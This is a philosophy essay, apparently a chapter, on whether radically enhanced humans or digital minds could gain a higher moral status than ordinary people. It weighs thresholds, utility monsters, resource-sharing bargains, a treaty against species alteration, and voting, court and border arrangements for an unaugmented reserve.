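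In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) disputes the premise about amounts, using a distinction from Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes moral status, while above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it but enormous ones may. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish, since students in the intermediate class vary a good deal. Perhaps all human persons belong to the same intermediate class. We would observe equality among them under either kind of threshold, so their equality doesn't show whether the brother, with 21,000 times his original capacity, is still in his sister's class.

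Agar argues that a moral status higher than ours probably exists, reasoning from the levels we know. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning also seems to have no upper limit, unlike knowledge of English, which someone could in principle complete. He thinks it would be surprising if there were no further level above ours. He admits that nobody can describe one, but he expects this, because anyone who really understood the reasoning that marks out a "post-person" could do that reasoning and so would be one. Similarly, anyone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof. Agar thinks the rest of us should defer to cleverer beings who are sincere, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

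But the mathematicians have nothing to gain from that equation, whereas the brother would gain a river. Sincerity is a weak safeguard, because people often sincerely overrate themselves. The inference from three levels is weak for a different reason. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, and a person differs from a sheep because she can reason about what to do. Each step up came with a new kind of ability, so the pattern gives little reason to expect another step from more of an existing one.

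McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects that Buchanan is right about larger amounts of the same abilities, but questions whether enhancement would bring only that. Self-consciousness seems to have emerged when several abilities already present in animals improved together, and enhancement might produce something equally new. McMahan suggests that posthumans might have a kind of free will that many people wrongly believe humans have, or might experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view.

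If the brother could feel the villagers' thirst as he decided about the river, he would probably decide better. It is less clear why his own thirst should then count for more than theirs. A surgeon with unusually steady hands deserves more trust in the operating theatre, but her skill doesn't give her priority for a kidney transplant. McMahan says his speculations prove nothing.

### What a higher status would allow

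McMahan measures status by how much it takes to justify sacrificing someone. Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves about a thousand others from murder. If posthumans had a higher status, saving 900 of them might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person, while killing one posthuman might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. A difference of this size would matter only in catastrophes.

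Agar expects a much larger difference. Doctors may not kill a person in an experiment, even to bring great benefits to others. This could be because she can reason, or because nobody involved has a higher status than she does. If the second explanation is right, she loses her protection when post-persons arrive. Agar favours it because we already sacrifice lower beings for higher ones, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or perform lethal experiments on monkeys to treat human diseases. Posthumans might find the sister's descendants ideal for research into their own illnesses, since the two groups share ancestors. The descendants could expect little in return, because monkeys used in Parkinson's research don't get priority over human patients for the resulting treatments.

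This view has the odd implication that a stranger's arrival could make it permissible to experiment on the sister, even though nothing about her had changed. The comparison also assumes that our treatment of animals is right. McMahan thinks the pleasure of eating meat is far too trivial to justify killing animals for it. For anyone who thinks much of what people do to animals is wrong, Agar's examples show what powerful beings allow themselves to do but are little evidence that it is permissible.

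Agar concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong, because it would expose existing people to serious harm and nobody has a duty to create post-persons. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that a higher status is possible but rejects this conclusion. For example, a posthuman who ended several diseases might leave the villagers better off overall, even after they gave up the river. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) objects that the argument favours ordinary persons. If post-persons really did matter more, their gains would have to count too.

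The brother is a further difficulty for Agar. A merely possible being loses nothing if nobody creates it, but the brother already exists and wants his next upgrade. Agar would need to argue that the danger to others justifies restricting what the brother does to himself, which is harder to defend than not creating someone.

One philosopher even reverses the ranking. Jesse Gray argues that radically enhanced beings would have a lower moral status than ours.

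### Whether a threshold can support equality

McMahan also has doubts about the equality people already believe in. Some human beings have cognitive abilities, and the potential for them, no higher than a chimpanzee's. Most people would never kill such a person to save others with her organs, but many would kill the chimpanzee. If moral status depended on practical reasoning, she would be below the threshold. If it depended on belonging to the human species, she would be above it, but then we might need a biologist to determine the brother's moral status. McMahan has not found a property that puts every human after birth above the threshold and every animal below it, and that seems important enough to justify the difference in status.

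Sharp lines also trouble him because if an act that barely counts as torture is absolutely forbidden, one that is only trivially less bad may be permissible in an emergency. The brother's yearly upgrades would raise the same problem. If there were a second threshold, he might enter a clinic as his sister's equal and leave as her superior after a change of one per cent.

McMahan finds the idea of a single line in moral status, with all of us and all posthumans above it and all animals below, "too congenial to be true". His suspicion is fair, but it applies equally to a posthuman who concludes that a second line places posthumans above us.

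These doubts show that a reserve's founders would be unwise to base its residents' equality on the ability to reason, because some residents would fail that test and posthumans would easily pass it. The doubts don't show that people are unequal. Another option is to drop levels of status and say that every being that can feel counts. Any difference in how we should treat two beings would then come from what each has to gain or lose.

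### More good from the same river

On that approach the brother might still win. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, define a super-beneficiary as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". Robert Nozick called such a being a utility monster in 1974. They distinguish it from a "super-patient", which has a higher moral status. They write mainly about digital minds but note that enhanced or uploaded humans might share some of the advantages.

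A mind on fast hardware could live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Its pleasures could also be stronger than ours. Evolution favored intense pain more than intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers would not have to copy this imbalance, and they could also leave out boredom.

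Digital minds also need less to live on and can copy themselves quickly. A forum critique, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so together. The difference matters for the reserve because a single brother might eventually have all the water and power he could use, but if he kept making copies, there would always be another mind that needed more.

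Shulman and Bostrom ask what would follow if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The energy that keeps one human alive for a year would then support 120 years of digital life. The table shows what happens as a reserve of 100 people gives up its energy, assuming that a year of life is equally good for everyone.

| Residents who lose their energy | Years of human life, per year | Years of digital life, per year | Total |
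|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 6,000 | 6,050 |
| 99 | 1 | 11,880 | 11,881 |
| 100 | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

A rule that maximises total welfare would require closing the reserve. Even the last resident would have to die, because the energy that keeps her alive for one year could support 120 years of digital life. This would be true even if each of her years were a hundred times as good as a digital year.

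### Dividing things up

An equal income for everyone would not save an unaugmented person. Suppose a fund pays 1,000 humans £1,000 a week each. If digital minds join the scheme and multiply until there are a million claimants, each gets £1 a week, which may be enough to run a digital mind but won't feed a person. Yudkowsky's plan to divide the Solar System into equal shares avoided this problem by making the division only once.

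A fixed share for the whole reserve works in a similar way. If the residents always receive the valley and its river, their share doesn't shrink however many copies the brother makes. But it also stays the same when circumstances change. If a disaster left a million digital minds about to lose power, and the valley had a surplus, following the rule strictly would mean letting them die.

One response to such a disaster is to give priority to the worse off, counting a benefit for more when the person who receives it has less. Suppose the brother is 20 times as well off as his sister's great-granddaughter, and a unit of energy does him 120 times as much good as it would do her. If the weight of a benefit is inversely proportional to how well off the recipient is, his gain counts 6 times as much as hers (120 ÷ 20), and he gets the energy. If the weight is inversely proportional to the square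 of how well off the recipient is, his gain counts only 0.3 times as much (120 ÷ 400), and she keeps it. The principle therefore protects her only if the weight falls fast enough as people become better off.

Even strong priority for the worse off protects her only against the claims of those who are better off than she is. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners might routinely delete outdated digital minds and replace them with newer ones. A mind that could live for centuries but will be shut off next week is much worse off than a healthy woman in a pleasant valley. If there were enough such minds, giving priority to the worse off would empty the reserve almost as surely as maximizing total welfare would.

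Shulman and Bostrom suggest a bargain instead. They compare three ways of dividing resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. Someone who cares only about total welfare would find the split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as getting everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be vast. For scale, 0.01 per cent of the Solar System's mass is about 33 Earths. Anyone unsure which moral theory is right gives up little by accepting the split, and avoids the risk of losing nearly everything.

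The bargain is attractive beforehand, but a committed maximiser would want to break it once the super-beneficiaries exist, because giving them the humans' 0.01 per cent would still do more good than leaving it with the humans. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement, much as societies already support expensive minorities, including white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it is wrong to design minds so that they will consent. This is easier to defend for a new mind, because programmers have to give it some preferences. The brother already has preferences, so he would have to choose to keep his promise through every later upgrade.

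### A treaty against a new species

If the brother broke his promise, his sister's descendants might foresee it. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argue in *Protecting the Endangered Human* that human cloning would lead to attempts to engineer "better" children, and that success would produce a new species or subspecies. Its members would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary humans, knowing this, might try to kill them first. Annas and colleagues therefore call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

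Annas and colleagues propose a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species that would require countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one whose inheritable genes had been deliberately changed. Countries could not opt out of individual articles. Annas and colleagues want the ban to come first, so that supporters of the technology have to prove it is safe and persuade a body representing everyone on Earth to lift the ban.

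The treaty would not stop the brother, because implants and silicon neurons are not inherited. It would limit Brennan's plan to enhance each generation before birth, insofar as the plan used inheritable genes. But the danger of violence comes from the difference in power, however it arose. If the argument is sound, the treaty is too narrow, and a broader one would have to restrict what adults do to their own bodies.

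Bostrom answered the prediction in a 2005 essay, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. He thought people were more likely to differ by degrees, with the enhanced and unenhanced overlapping, than to divide into two species. He pointed out that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already join forces and enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't. This is reassuring about a mixed society, but less so about a reserve, which sorts people into two groups and puts a border between them. The comparison with height also leaves out the possibility that enhanced people might have weapons that unenhanced people can't understand.

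A pre-emptive attack makes sense for the weaker side only while it has some chance of winning. If the brother's abilities doubled every seventy years, the villagers might be able to harm him in the first century but hardly in the sixth. The risk of war would therefore be greatest early on, when the two sides could still bargain as near-equals.

Other defenders of genetic enhancement doubt that a ban would hold. Annas and colleagues cite Gregory Stock, who argues that every country would have an economic incentive to break the treaty and capture the market. They also discuss Lee Silver, who expects parents' ambition to divide humanity into the "GenRich" and the "naturals" whatever governments do, and Colin Tudge, who hopes that most people will reject the technology on their own.

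The record since then is mixed. In November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend talks on a cloning treaty, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). National laws achieved more. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts more than 50 countries whose rules forbid inheritable changes, 29 of them parties to the Council of Europe's binding biomedicine convention. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court sent him to prison for three years. Prohibition has kept the practice rare, but people have so far had little to gain from breaking the bans, and a reliable way to raise intelligence would give them more reason to try.

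Annas and colleagues also base human rights on membership of one species, so they fear that altering the species would weaken those rights. A defender of enhancement can base rights on personhood instead. The brother would then keep his rights and owe the villagers exactly what he owed them before. That answers the worry in theory, but people have enslaved others whose personhood should have been obvious.

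### Votes and judges

Equal moral status doesn't guarantee equal legal powers. A ten-year-old has full moral status but can't vote or take out a mortgage. If voting and signing contracts came to require abilities that only augmented people had, a government could treat the sister as a minor while sincerely believing that she mattered as much as anyone.

If she kept her vote in a shared parliament, it might have little effect. The brother could outvote eighteen thousand residents by making eighteen thousand copies of himself. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies should have to share a single vote with them. They argue that this rule need not discriminate against digital minds, because people would accept it for themselves if they could duplicate at will. But it would not stop a majority of new, distinct minds from outvoting her, and they would have a good democratic claim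 to set taxes and rewrite property law.

A double majority would give the residents more protection. Any law about the valley would need the support of most voters in each group. Northern Ireland's assembly has used a rule like this for its most contentious decisions since the 1998 peace agreement. But its power-sharing system also lets either side bring down the government, and the region had no working executive from 2017 to 2020 or from 2022 to 2024. The residents of a small reserve might accept such deadlock, since they mostly want things to stay as they are, but augmented people with urgent needs would find it harder to tolerate.

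Disputes over the river would also need a judge. An augmented judge might favour the brother, while an unaugmented one might not understand his evidence. From the fourteenth century until 1870, English law let a foreigner on trial ask for a jury half made up of foreigners. A court could similarly divide its seats between augmented and unaugmented people, though the augmented half might be able to persuade the others of almost anything.

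Requiring the brother to give evidence that residents could check would help. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a crossword, so he might be able to prove in a few pages that his cooling system would not harm the fish. If he couldn't, the court could put the burden of proof on him, as Annas and colleagues want for genetics, and leave the river as it is. He would sometimes lose when he was right, because some true claims have no short proof.

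### What a border concedes

Separate territories would make most of these arrangements unnecessary. The sister's people would have their own elected parliament and their own judges, and they could sign a lease without needing superhuman abilities. Drawing a border means accepting that the two groups can't easily share institutions, but it doesn't have to mean that one group matters less. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, the same as India.

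Whether a reserve for unaugmented people would insult them depends partly on who creates it. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that separate schools for black and white children were inherently unequal. White officials had imposed those schools on families who wanted to share the better ones. A reserve would carry the same insult if augmented people built it to keep the others out of the way, but not if its residents had asked for it and could leave.

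Even a border that both sides wanted would last only as long as the stronger side respected it. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American tribes, and in 1903 its Supreme Court held that Congress could override them. Settlers wanted the tribes' land, whereas few countries would gain anything by taking away Nauru's vote. The valley's position is closer to Nauru's as long as the brother can cool his computers elsewhere.
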